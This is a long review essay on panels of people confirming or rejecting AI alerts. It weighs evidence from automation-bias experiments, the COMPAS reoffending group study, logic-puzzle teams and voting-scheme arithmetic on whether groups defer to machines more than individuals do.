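# Group adjudication of AI alerts and the drift toward agreeing with the machine

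## What a review panel does with an AI alert, and what counts as drift

Organisations use AI systems to search large numbers of cases and flag the few that seem to need action, such as a scan with a suspected cancer, a face that matches a photograph on file, or a post that breaks a platform's rules. These flags are called alerts. Adjudication is the human decision to confirm or reject an alert, and it is sometimes made by a panel of two or more people who produce one verdict together. The panel exists largely to catch the machine's mistakes, and it may do that better than one person could, but it may also come to agree with the machine more than the evidence warrants. Few experiments test this directly and their results conflict, so much of the case rests on older research into human groups with no machine present.

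*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a hospital system where software checks each chest scan for blood clots in the lung as it enters the queue. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top and displays a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. One radiologist signs the report. Suppose instead that three had to sign together. One looks at the highlighted vessel and calls it a clot, and a second agrees. The third had taken the dark patch for a flaw in the image, but looks at the heat map again and goes along, so the panel confirms the alert unanimously.

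How much of that unanimity came from the software depends on when the three panel members saw its answer. If the alert brought the case to them, none of them formed a view without it. The alert can also arrive while they are reading. In the hospital data, 99.7% of alerts for the median radiologist appeared after the case was open. Or each member can write down a verdict before seeing the machine's. Experimenters like this last order because it shows who changed their mind, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that few real workplaces ask for a human-only decision first, and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, went further and kept the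 machine from advising anyone. They had a human and an AI judge separately, and called in a second human only when the two disagreed.

### One hundred alerts

Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. Under-reliance is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Knowing how often people agree with the machine is not enough to calculate either share. For example, a machine might raise 100 alerts, 90 of them true and 10 false, and four panels might each adjudicate all 100.

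| Panel | True alerts confirmed (of 90) | False alerts confirmed (of 10) | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning: rejects exactly the false alerts | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Random: rejects one alert in ten, blindly | 81 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82 |
| Inverted: rejects only true alerts | 80 | 10 | 90% | 100% | 11% | 80 |
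| Rubber-stamp: confirms everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 90 |

Three of these panels agree with the machine 90% of the time. The discerning panel could not do better. The inverted panel catches none of the machine's errors and rejects ten true alerts. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that when people follow a 90%-accurate machine 90% of the time, their final decisions can be anywhere from 80% to 100% correct. A high agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a panel is judging alerts well.

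The rubber-stamp panel is the awkward one. It does no work, and it beats the random panel by eight decisions. People who cannot tell true alerts from false ones lose accuracy, on average, with every rejection, so long as the machine is right more often than not. There is also a ceiling on useful scepticism. With this machine, a panel that rejects more than 20 of the 100 alerts will end up less accurate than the machine working alone, however well it chooses them. (All of this counts the two mistakes as equally bad. Where a false face match leads to an arrest, they are not, and a panel might sensibly give up some accuracy to avoid one.)

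*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs of excessive reliance: people accept suggestions more often than the machine is right, they accept wrong suggestions more readily than right ones, or wrong suggestions overturn their right answers more often than right suggestions correct their wrong ones. The random panel would show neither of the first two signs, because it accepts exactly 90% of alerts, whether right or wrong, yet it would miss nine false alerts in ten. Only the third sign takes into account what people would have decided unaided, which is the most important information.

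In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a label that was right 80% of the time. When the label was wrong, the tutors gave the same wrong answer in 66% of cases and the lay participants in 76%. These figures overstate reliance on the AI, because with no label on the screen the tutors still gave that wrong answer 52% of the time and the lay participants 54%. The label itself accounts for about 14 percentage points among the tutors and 22 among the lay participants. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the general rule that reliance can't be inferred from a person's final answer when their first answer already matched the AI's.

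### What separates drift from its neighbours

Drift is a shift in a panel's decisions toward the machine's recommendation, beyond what the machine's accuracy justifies. It is measured against the decisions of lone reviewers or against the members' own first judgments. If members record those judgments before seeing the alert, any later shift combines the machine's influence on each person with the effect of the group. If they record them after seeing the alert but before anyone speaks, the judgments already reflect the machine's influence, and any further shift is probably due to the group. Comparing panels with lone reviewers who saw the same alerts isolates roughly the same group effect.

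A panel can be right to agree with the AI more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines over-reliance as relying on the AI more than a rational decision-maker would after weighing the available signals correctly. It also separates the accuracy lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from the accuracy lost by following it in the wrong cases. By this standard, a panel that rubber-stamps alerts is at fault only if the case files contain evidence that would expose a false alert. Whether deference is warranted therefore depends on what the panel could have found out, which is rarely clear from field data.

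Drift also differs from each reviewer's own bias toward agreeing with the AI. If three reviewers would each have confirmed a false alert alone, and they confirm it as a panel, the panel has reproduced their bias without adding to it.

In the hospital data, radiologists agreed with the software more over time, rejecting about 30% of clot alerts in the first year and about 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The radiologists may have seen how flagged patients turned out and learned that the software was good. They may have developed automation bias. Or the hospital's incentives, including fear of liability for a missed clot, may have made agreeing safer. We can't tell from the records which explanation holds, because apart from a small set of follow-up scans they include no later check on who was right. Among the readers who disagreed most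 in a given year, the rejection rate at the 95th percentile fell from about 65% to 30% and then rose to about 50% by year five, which doesn't fit well with steadily growing deference. These radiologists also signed off individually, so the trend is weak evidence of what happens when people decide together.

### Automation bias in one person

Automation bias is a person's tendency to use a machine's output instead of checking other available information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace it to the user's experience and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's rules and training. The bias produces commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A panel that sees only flagged cases mostly risks commission errors, because it never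 sees the cases the machine missed.

To demonstrate the bias cleanly, an experimenter needs a task in which following the machine's mistakes is never justified. The psychologist Linda Skitka used such a task in *Automation*, a 1998 report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended the response. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong directives, which made it 94% reliable on either count. Skitka told the participants that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who checked the instruments could see when a directive was wrong.

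On average, participants followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one person followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. They did this even though they underrated the aid, guessing on average that its directives were right about 82% of the time, well below its true accuracy. People with the aid also made more omission errors. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for people working without one.

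Yet the aid helped overall. Participants who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. A manager who looked only at total scores would reasonably have kept the aid. The harm appeared only in the few cases where the machine failed, which are the cases human oversight is meant to catch.

Skitka also asked participants about their attitudes, and those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. The sample was only 39 people and the correlation cannot show which came first, but it suggests that people may treat a machine somewhat as they would treat a colleague who is already handling the job. The study left open whether people never looked at the gauges or looked and discounted them. This matters for panels because a second reviewer helps if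 the first never looked, but may do little if people look and discount what they see. Skitka later tested two-person crews on the same task, and those results belong with the comparison of groups and individuals.

Students who had to work a joystick, watch four gauges and catch any in the red within ten seconds were in a quite different position from a panel reviewing a case file, but professionals with more time have shown the same weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3%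 to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment is more useful as evidence that experts are susceptible than as an estimate of how far accuracy would fall in practice, because the suggestions were planted and were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

The tendency to agree with the machine is common but not universal, and other radiologists appear to lean the opposite way. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI tool for bleeding in the skull. About half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only 3.1% trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. Most did not consider its false alarms rare enough to be acceptable, which probably explains much of this distrust. What people say about trust is weaker evidence than how they respond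 to a wrong suggestion, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

### More to look at, no better at catching errors

One possible remedy is to show people more of how the machine reached its answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable. An AI advised them, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on exactly 75%. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, a written explanation, or both.

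People agreed with correct advice 67.8% of the time with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest, but their overrides of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They lost nearly nine points in catching bad advice for every ten they gained in following good advice, which is close to what would happen if they had simply started agreeing more often. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, agreeing more often still raised their accuracy, from 61.8% to 66.9%, though they remained less accurate than the AI alone. With a machine that was usually wrong, the same change in behaviour would have lowered their accuracy, so a rise in accuracy cannot show that people have become better judges of the advice.

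The drop in overrides across all four displays is within the range of chance. Showing the separate verdicts, on its own, reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, a difference that just clears the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect came from listings on which the two verdicts agreed, where overrides of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25%. Where the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Both verdicts came from the same model, and the AI was right on 75% of the listings whether they matched or not, so agreement was no sign of accuracy in this experiment. People seem to have taken it for corroboration anyway. Nobody in the study worked with anyone else, so applying this to panels is an inference, but the situations are similar because agreement among three reviewers who have all looked at the same heat map can also add very little evidence.

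### The argument for drift

The case that panels will do worse than their members at resisting a machine's mistakes can be set out in five premises.

1. Each reviewer, working alone, leans toward the machine's answer, even in many cases where it is wrong.
2. Voting rules increase a lean that the members share. If most of them would confirm a false alert, a majority vote confirms it more often than a single member would.
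3. Hearing colleagues side with the machine adds pressure to do the same, because their answers look like evidence or because it is awkward to differ.
4. Discussion favours what all the members have seen. They have all seen the alert, while a detail that only one of them noticed tends to go unmentioned.
5. People who share a duty check less, since each can suppose that someone else has looked.

If all five premises hold, a panel should confirm more false alerts than its members would have confirmed separately. The argument does not need every premise, but it depends heavily on individual reviewers' tendency to agree with the machine, because that tendency determines which way voting and social pressure push the panel. If reviewers distrust the software, the same forces should push the panel toward rejecting alerts, including true ones, and some panels do this. Most of the evidence for the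 remaining premises comes from groups deciding without AI, so each premise has to be tested separately, where possible against experiments that included AI in the task.

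## Do groups follow the machine more than individuals do?

Three experiments have each compared groups with individuals on the same task, using the same machine, and their results conflict. In a flight simulation from the late 1990s, pairs followed the machine's mistakes about as often as people working alone. Groups followed them more often than individuals in a 2023 experiment on predicting reoffending, and less often in a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles. The designs differ in several ways at once, so their details matter more than usual.

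### Pairs in a flight simulator

The earliest comparison comes from the same NASA report as Skitka's solo experiment. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published it as a journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (2000). They recruited 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. The task and the automated aid were the same as before, but there were four flights instead of eight. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for an airline co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to flag six events and gave six wrong directives.

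Across pairs and solo students, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Skitka gives no separate figures for the two groups, but reports that a second person had no significant effect on either kind of error.

That result is worse than it sounds, because two people who check independently should catch far more errors than one. Suppose a lone student follows 54% of wrong directives, or 3.25 out of six, and a second student checks independently and equally well. The pair should then follow a wrong directive only when both miss the error, which would happen about 29% of the time, or in fewer than two of the six cases. By the same reasoning, missed events should fall from nearly two in six to fewer than one. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, an improvement of that size would have been hard to miss, although a gain of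 half an error could easily have gone undetected.

The co-pilots were not really independent checkers, though, because they also had sums to do, and when they spotted a wrong directive they had to warn the pilot before the pilot acted on it. They may also have checked less because someone else was checking. The experiment is good evidence that adding a busy second person achieves little, but weaker evidence about a panel with time to read a file. It is not evidence of drift, since the pairs followed the aid no more than individuals did.

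Explaining the bias to people worked better than giving them a partner. Participants who were told beforehand that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, and who learned about the two kinds of error that result, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives (43%). Those told only that they could check the aid followed 3.84, and those told that they must check it followed 3.31. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference, and none of the instructions reduced the number of missed events.

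A parallel NASA study put pilots in two-person crews and found the bias there too, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. *Check the box!* (2023), a paper on AI in hiring, still cites the student experiment as evidence that deciding in teams does not reduce automation bias. The experiment is weak evidence for that claim because half of each team was doing arithmetic.

### Groups predicting reoffending

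The strongest evidence that groups follow a machine more than individuals do comes from *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 326 paid online workers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, participants saw eight facts, including age, race, past offences and current charge, alongside a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm that several US states have used. The defendants came from real cases in Broward County, Florida, so the researchers knew who had gone on to reoffend.

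Everyone began with eight practice cases and learned after each one whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right on five of the eight (62.5%). Participants could see its predictions and averaged 63.1%, so they had no reason to think the algorithm was better than they were. They then predicted six more cases without feedback, earning 40 cents for each correct prediction. Some people worked alone. The rest joined a text chatroom in groups of three, identified by animal avatars, and had to agree on one prediction before moving on. Some of them dropped out, which left 93 individuals and 92 groups, 49 with three members and 43 with two.

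| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Predicted correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in accuracy. Accuracy barely changed because groups followed both correct and wrong predictions more often than individuals did. Groups followed 76% of correct predictions and 68% of wrong ones, a gap of eight percentage points. Individuals followed 63% and 53%, a gap of ten. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases that the researchers drew from. Over 100 such cases, a group would follow about seven more correct predictions than an individual would, but also six or seven more wrong ones, so the two effects would nearly cancel out. If groups changed their behaviour in the same way with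 a 90%-accurate machine, they would gain about 12 correct decisions and lose one or two, without judging the predictions any better.

Some deference was sensible for anyone doing this task, because people in a pilot study without the algorithm got only 47.5% of these cases right, slightly worse than a coin toss. But that gave groups no more reason to defer than individuals had, so their extra 15 points of over-reliance fit the definition of drift fairly well.

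Part of the gap may arise because combining several people's votes magnifies whatever lean most of them share. The study's design may also have widened it. The first message in every chatroom came from a "risk analysis bot" that repeated COMPAS's prediction, so groups saw the prediction twice and individuals saw it once. The researchers had also meant to put 22 of the 93 individuals in groups, but those people found no partners. The repeated message is harder to dismiss than this switch, which probably matters little because the two sets of participants had performed alike on the practice cases.

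### How groups used the algorithm in discussion

The chat logs contain hints of how talking could add to the effect. Many groups began with the algorithm's prediction, and one member's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction." Starting there may anchor a discussion, meaning the first answer given pulls later judgments toward it. Others formed a view from the profile and then cited the algorithm in support. One argued that a woman with a clean record for 42 years would not reoffend, and added that the machine agreed.

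Some groups used the algorithm to break a tie. In one chat, a member thought that a defendant who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another disagreed. The third wavered, then wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member, now unsure, offered to go along with the others. Deferring to the algorithm is an easy way to end an argument because neither side has to concede to the other.

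Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making*, found something similar among consumers. Across five studies, people were less averse to an algorithm's recommendations when choosing jointly than when choosing alone. The researchers attribute this to a stronger preference for neutrality in joint decisions. Algorithms were also more popular when the partners had different goals. The studies tested which recommender people choose, not whether they follow wrong advice, but a wish for a neutral party would explain the tiebreaks well.

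Chiang and colleagues give examples of these patterns but don't count them, so it isn't clear how much of the extra over-reliance came from tiebreaks and how much from anchoring. Some groups never mentioned the algorithm.

Other groups overruled the model. In one chat, a member wrote that the case could go either way and noted that the model predicted reoffending. A second member disagreed with the model because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first had been as a juvenile. The other two agreed at once. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups side with the model when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member is sure.

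The confidence ratings are consistent with this. When individuals correctly overruled COMPAS, they rated their confidence at 3.81 out of 5 on average, and group members rated theirs at 4.09. Confidence did not differ reliably between groups and individuals when they followed the algorithm, or when they overruled it and were wrong. Although groups were more confident when they correctly overruled it, they rejected only 32% of the algorithm's wrong predictions, while individuals rejected 47%.

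Group members also gave the algorithm more credit for correct decisions than individuals did. At the end, participants learned the true outcomes and divided the credit or blame for each decision on a pie chart, where 1 stands for an equal share. For correct decisions, people who had worked alone gave themselves 1.10 and the algorithm 0.89, while group members gave themselves 1.01 and the algorithm 0.96. For wrong decisions, the blame given to the algorithm did not differ reliably between groups and individuals.

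COMPAS was also racially biased on these cases. It wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, against 11.1% of the White defendants who did not. Although groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, their accuracy differed less by race. Groups were 1.8 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, compared with 14 points for individuals. Other measures of fairness showed no reliable difference between groups and individuals.

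### Groups whose members thought differently

Chiang and colleagues also tested whether groups with more varied outlooks deferred less to the algorithm. Some days before the main experiment, every participant judged eight defendants without the algorithm's help. The defendants' profiles were nearly identical except for race and the seriousness of the charge. For each participant, the researchers took the share of Black defendants the person expected to reoffend and subtracted the share of White defendants. They did the same for felonies and misdemeanours. These two numbers made up the person's "cognitive style". A group counted as diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in broadly opposite directions (that is, if the cosine of the angle between their pairs of scores was negative).

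The 13 diverse groups agreed with COMPAS 60% of the time, the same rate as individuals, while the other 79 groups agreed with it 75% of the time. The diverse groups were no more accurate. This was an exploratory analysis of a small number of groups, and group size may explain some of the difference. A group counted as diverse only if every member differed from every other, which is easier for two people to meet than three, so many of the diverse groups were probably pairs.

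### Teams solving logic puzzles

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 46 master's students 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles, including number patterns and anagrams. Everyone answered alone before seeing the machine's advice. Twenty-two students worked alone with the advice, and the others worked face to face in teams of four. The advice seemed to come from a chatbot, but the researchers had scripted it to be right on 13 puzzles and wrong on six, with a written explanation each time. They made the first nine answers correct to build trust. The paper reports six teams, although its statistics fit seven.

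On each puzzle, everyone had a minute to answer privately. "AI-first" teams then saw the advice and had two minutes to discuss the puzzle. "Group-first" teams discussed it for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the advice and had one more minute to reach a final answer. Solo students had two minutes with the advice.

AI-first teams ended with 79% of the puzzles right and group-first teams with 75%. Solo students got 69%, about the same as the machine's 68%. The teams' lead over the machine could be due to chance, even though the test made a significant result more likely by treating a team's 19 answers as independent when they all came from the same four people.

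The paper measures automation bias more narrowly than over-reliance, counting only cases in which people had the right answer, received wrong advice and ended up wrong. Teams made this error significantly less often than solo students, although the paper shows the difference only on a chart and doesn't give its size. The finding rests on very few decisions. Seven teams each received six wrong suggestions, which makes 42 cases, and only those where the team started out right, perhaps half, can count.

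The researchers also defined a team's starting answer differently from an individual's. For AI-first teams, they combined the members' private answers, weighted by each person's confidence. For group-first teams, they used the answer the team had agreed on before receiving the advice. An answer that several people support is probably harder to change than one person's guess. This is an advantage of working in a team, but a panel that first learns of a case from an alert has not yet formed such an answer.

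Natali and colleagues found that group-first teams showed less automation bias than AI-first teams, but more often made the opposite error of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. They suggest that early discussion made opinions harder to change and reduced the machine's influence. However, group-first teams also had half as long to consider the advice, which could also explain the pattern. The comparison appears to involve only three AI-first teams and four group-first teams.

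The figures for the group-first teams don't give much support to the paper's further conclusion that discussion with peers improved performance most. The members' private answers, combined by confidence, produced 38 errors. A minute of discussion reduced these to 32, which left the teams right 58% of the time, still well behind the machine. After they had seen the machine's advice and talked for another minute, they made 19 errors. Most of the improvement came after they saw the advice, although nobody can separate its effect from that of the extra minute of discussion.

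*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, helps to explain why neither order is always better. In two laboratory experiments on prediction tasks, teams adopted an algorithm's advice more readily when it came early, and generally made better decisions as a result. But early advice also led them to put less effort into working out together how the available facts related to the outcome. When the algorithm was poor, adopting its advice more readily and reasoning less together lowered their performance. These results suggest that showing a panel the alert first helps when the detector is good and does harm when it is bad, and also makes the panel less able to tell whether the detector is good.

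### Testing the explanations

| | Flight crews | Reoffending | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Skitka and colleagues | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
| Groups / individuals | 48 / 48 | 92 / 93 | 6 or 7 / 22 |
| Private answer before the machine's | No | No | Yes |
| Members could prove the machine wrong | Yes, from the instruments | No | Yes, by solving the puzzle |
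| Contact | In person | Text chat | Face to face |
| Machine's accuracy | High | 57% | 68% |
| Groups followed wrong advice | About as often | More often | Less often |

Chance may explain much of the conflict. The puzzle result could disappear with another dozen teams, and the flight experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The reoffending experiment provides the strongest evidence. If groups and individuals agreed with COMPAS equally often, a gap as large as the one observed would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

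The experiments also used different measures. Chiang and colleagues counted every case in which people ended up with the machine's wrong answer, including cases they would have got wrong unaided. Natali and colleagues counted only right answers that people abandoned. A group could do worse than individuals on the first measure but better on the second, for instance if its members seldom gave up a right answer but often accepted the machine's answer when none of them had a view. This could explain some of the conflict even if the groups behaved alike.

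The machine's accuracy explains little. The extra deference appeared with COMPAS, the least accurate of the three machines, but if groups deferred more to better machines, it should have appeared with the flight aid. The machine's advantage over unaided people does not explain the difference between the experiments either. COMPAS beat people working without it by about nine percentage points, and the scripted chatbot beat the puzzle teams' starting answers by 10 to 18, so the puzzle teams had, if anything, more reason to defer.

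Whether people can prove an answer looks more important. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others, step by step, why the machine is wrong. Nobody can prove from eight facts that a defendant will stay out of trouble for two years, so proof can't settle a disagreement about it, but the group can end it by accepting the machine's answer. However, proof is only useful if somebody looks for it and has time to tell the others. The flight crews could have proved the aid wrong by looking at a gauge, yet having a second person did not help them.

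Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice seems to help even people who work alone. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment with physicians, diagnoses were most accurate when the AI's advice came after an initial diagnosis, apparently because the physicians had gone through the clinical information more thoroughly. But the solo students in the puzzle experiment also answered first, so this benefit cannot explain why teams did better. Private answers may help a team because they give it several answers that the machine has not influenced. If four people each have an even chance of solving a puzzle, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will solve it about 94% of the time. The true figure is lower because real puzzles that stump one person tend to stump others. If the answer can be proved, one person who finds it may be enough to correct the rest.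 In the reoffending experiment, by contrast, all the members saw COMPAS's prediction before they had formed a view.

General research on advice points the same way. *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2019) reports three studies in which 303 pairs and 194 individuals made an initial judgment and then received advice. The pairs gave the advice less weight than the individuals did. The researchers' explanation is that pairs realise an outside opinion adds less to two judgments than to one, but fail to notice when their own two judgments are not independent. If the same holds for advice from an AI, a panel that has already reached a joint view would probably give that advice less weight than an individual would, sometimes with unjustified confidence in its own view.

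It is hard to say how much the medium of discussion contributed. Typing a long explanation is tedious, and anonymous strangers earning 40 cents for a correct answer have little reason to persist with one. Fellow students at a table can point at the puzzle as they explain. But the flight crews also worked in person and gained nothing detectable from it, so being in the same room is not enough.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving groups and individuals the same machine and varying only whether they answer privately first and whether the cases have provable answers. None of the three studies did this. On present evidence, drift is most likely when members see the alert before judging the case themselves, the file lacks the evidence to settle the question, and they must agree on a verdict. Many real panels work under these conditions, including those that decide whether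 a borderline post breaks a platform's rules.

None of the three experiments followed the same group over weeks or months either, so they cannot show whether a standing panel would come to agree with its software more over time, as the individual radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' hospital data did. A panel that began to confirm too many alerts would have little to correct it if it rarely learned how its cases turned out.

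## How voting rules and jury deliberation increase a shared lean

In the reoffending experiment, groups agreed with COMPAS more often than individuals did. Persuasion or social pressure may have caused this gap, but if groups usually adopt the majority's view, some of it could have appeared without anyone changing their mind.

### From first opinions to a verdict

In 1973 the psychologist James Davis proposed a way to describe group decisions that leaves out the conversation. A social decision scheme lists every way the members' opinions could split before they talk and gives the probability of each verdict for each split. Three reviewers judging an alert can split in four ways, and the table shows the chance that the panel confirms the alert for each split under four possible schemes.

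| Members who would confirm | Proportional | Majority wins | Equal chances | One objector wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall, if each member would confirm 60% of the time | 60% | 65% | 58% | 22% |

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, used schemes like these to find when groups are more biased than individuals. They knew of no study in which groups had followed a strictly proportional scheme, but that scheme is a useful baseline because it reproduces the members' own rates exactly. Majority schemes have the most support, particularly for questions where nobody can prove an answer. The equal-chances scheme has fitted a few unusual guessing tasks, and may apply when members care little about their answers or a great deal about getting along. A single objector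 can win when the objection is easy to prove, as with a mistake in arithmetic.

A scheme sums up everything that happens between the first opinions and the verdict, including argument, pressure and fatigue. A group can therefore follow a majority scheme without voting, as long as the side that starts out larger usually wins.

The majority column follows from a short formula. Suppose each of three members would confirm an alert with probability *p*, independently of the others. All three would confirm it with probability *p*³, and exactly two would with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding these gives the chance of a majority for confirming:

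*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

The formula leaves *p* = 0.5 unchanged, raises 0.6 to 0.65 and 0.8 to 0.90, and lowers 0.4 to 0.35 and 0.2 to 0.10. The panel therefore makes the more likely choice more often than a single member would. This effect increases with panel size. If 11 members would each confirm 60% of the time, a majority confirms 75% of the time. Kerr and colleagues cite the 1992 US presidential election, in which a six-point lead in the popular vote became a 37-point lead in the electoral college because nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who receives the most votes there.

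### The reoffending experiment as a voting problem

This arithmetic can be applied to the reoffending experiment, which had 49 groups of three and 43 pairs. The calculation below is only an illustration, and Chiang and colleagues did not make it. It assumes that trios went with their majority. Because pairs that disagree have no majority, it also assumes that they settled every disagreement by accepting COMPAS's answer, as one group in the chat logs proposed to do. A pair then rejects the machine's prediction only if both members would have rejected it alone, so it agrees with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². For *p*, the calculation uses the agreement rates of people who worked alone.

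| | Individuals | Predicted, trios | Predicted, pairs | Predicted, all groups | Observed, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with COMPAS | 60% | 65% | 84% | 74% | 73% |
| Followed wrong predictions | 53% | 54% | 78% | 65% | 68% |
| Followed correct predictions | 63% | 69% | 86% | 77% | 76% |

The predictions come within three percentage points of what the groups did, without assuming that anyone was persuaded. However, most of the predicted rise comes from the tiebreaker. If the pairs had settled disagreements by coin toss, they would have agreed with COMPAS 60% of the time, like individuals, and the prediction for all groups would drop from 74% to 63%. Majority rule on its own explains about three points of the 13-point difference between individuals and groups.

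The good fit is not proof. The three rows amount to only two tests, because the first row is roughly an average of the other two. The observed rates are also uncertain by about five points either way for all predictions and seven for wrong ones, so quite different models would fit too. For instance, the chatroom's repeated message about COMPAS's prediction might have made each member more likely to agree with it. If that raised each member's own rate of agreement to 73%, a proportional scheme would match the overall result exactly, without any effect from voting or tiebreaks.

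The assumptions are doubtful as well. Members' opinions were probably not independent, because they all saw the same eight facts and the same prediction. The calculation also assumes the same rate of agreement for every case and every person. If individuals instead agreed with COMPAS 90% of the time on half the cases and 30% of the time on the other half, their average would still be 60%, but the predicted rate for groups would fall from 74% to 67%.

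A better test would compare the pairs with the trios. If this explanation is right, pairs should have agreed with COMPAS about 84% of the time and trios about 65%. Chiang and colleagues' main results combine the two, but one result weakly counts against the explanation. The 13 groups with diverse outlooks agreed with COMPAS only 60% of the time, and many of them were probably pairs. If so, those pairs can't have been using the machine to settle every disagreement.

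The most direct method is to have all members record an answer before they talk, then count how often each split leads to each verdict. Kerr and colleagues recommend doing this routinely in studies of group bias, although it takes a lot of people. They calculate that comparing 12-person juries under two conditions, with at least ten juries for every possible split, would need 3,120 participants. The same calculation for three-person panels gives 240, but in practice more would be needed because some splits are rare.

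### When a bias grows and when it shrinks

A majority scheme can increase or reduce a bias, depending on how likely individual jurors are to convict. Kerr and colleagues give the example of an irrelevant fact, such as hostile press coverage, that makes individual jurors ten percentage points more likely to convict. A majority scheme makes the effect larger in juries if the fact raises jurors' conviction rate from 45% to 55%, but smaller if it raises the rate from 5% to 15%. With juries of three, the formula turns the first gap of ten points into 15 and the second into about five. For juries of that size, a small gap grows if the members' rates lie between about 21% and 79%, and shrinks outside that range.

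In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, a wrong label from GPT-4 raised the tutors' rate of giving that wrong answer from 52% to 66%. If three such tutors voted independently, the majority would give the wrong answer 53% of the time without the label and 73% with it. The label's effect would grow from 14 percentage points to 20, even though each tutor was influenced as much as before.

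A majority vote can also reduce the machine's influence while making errors more common. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly flag a certain kind of harmless case 85% of the time without a machine, and 95% of the time when the machine flags it too. A majority vote of three would cut the machine's effect from ten percentage points to about five, but it would raise the error rate on cases the machine flags from 95% to 99%.

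Experiments on real groups have produced mixed results, as this arithmetic suggests. Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals and groups on the same bias. The studies covered 15 biases, seven of which had only one study each. Groups were more biased than individuals in some studies, less biased in others, and about the same in the rest. More bias was the most common result, but not common enough to be a general rule. *Propagation of Individual Bias through Group Judgment* reports a similar split within a single project. Majority rule combined people's information well on some problems, but on the hardest ones it failed to reduce individuals' bias.

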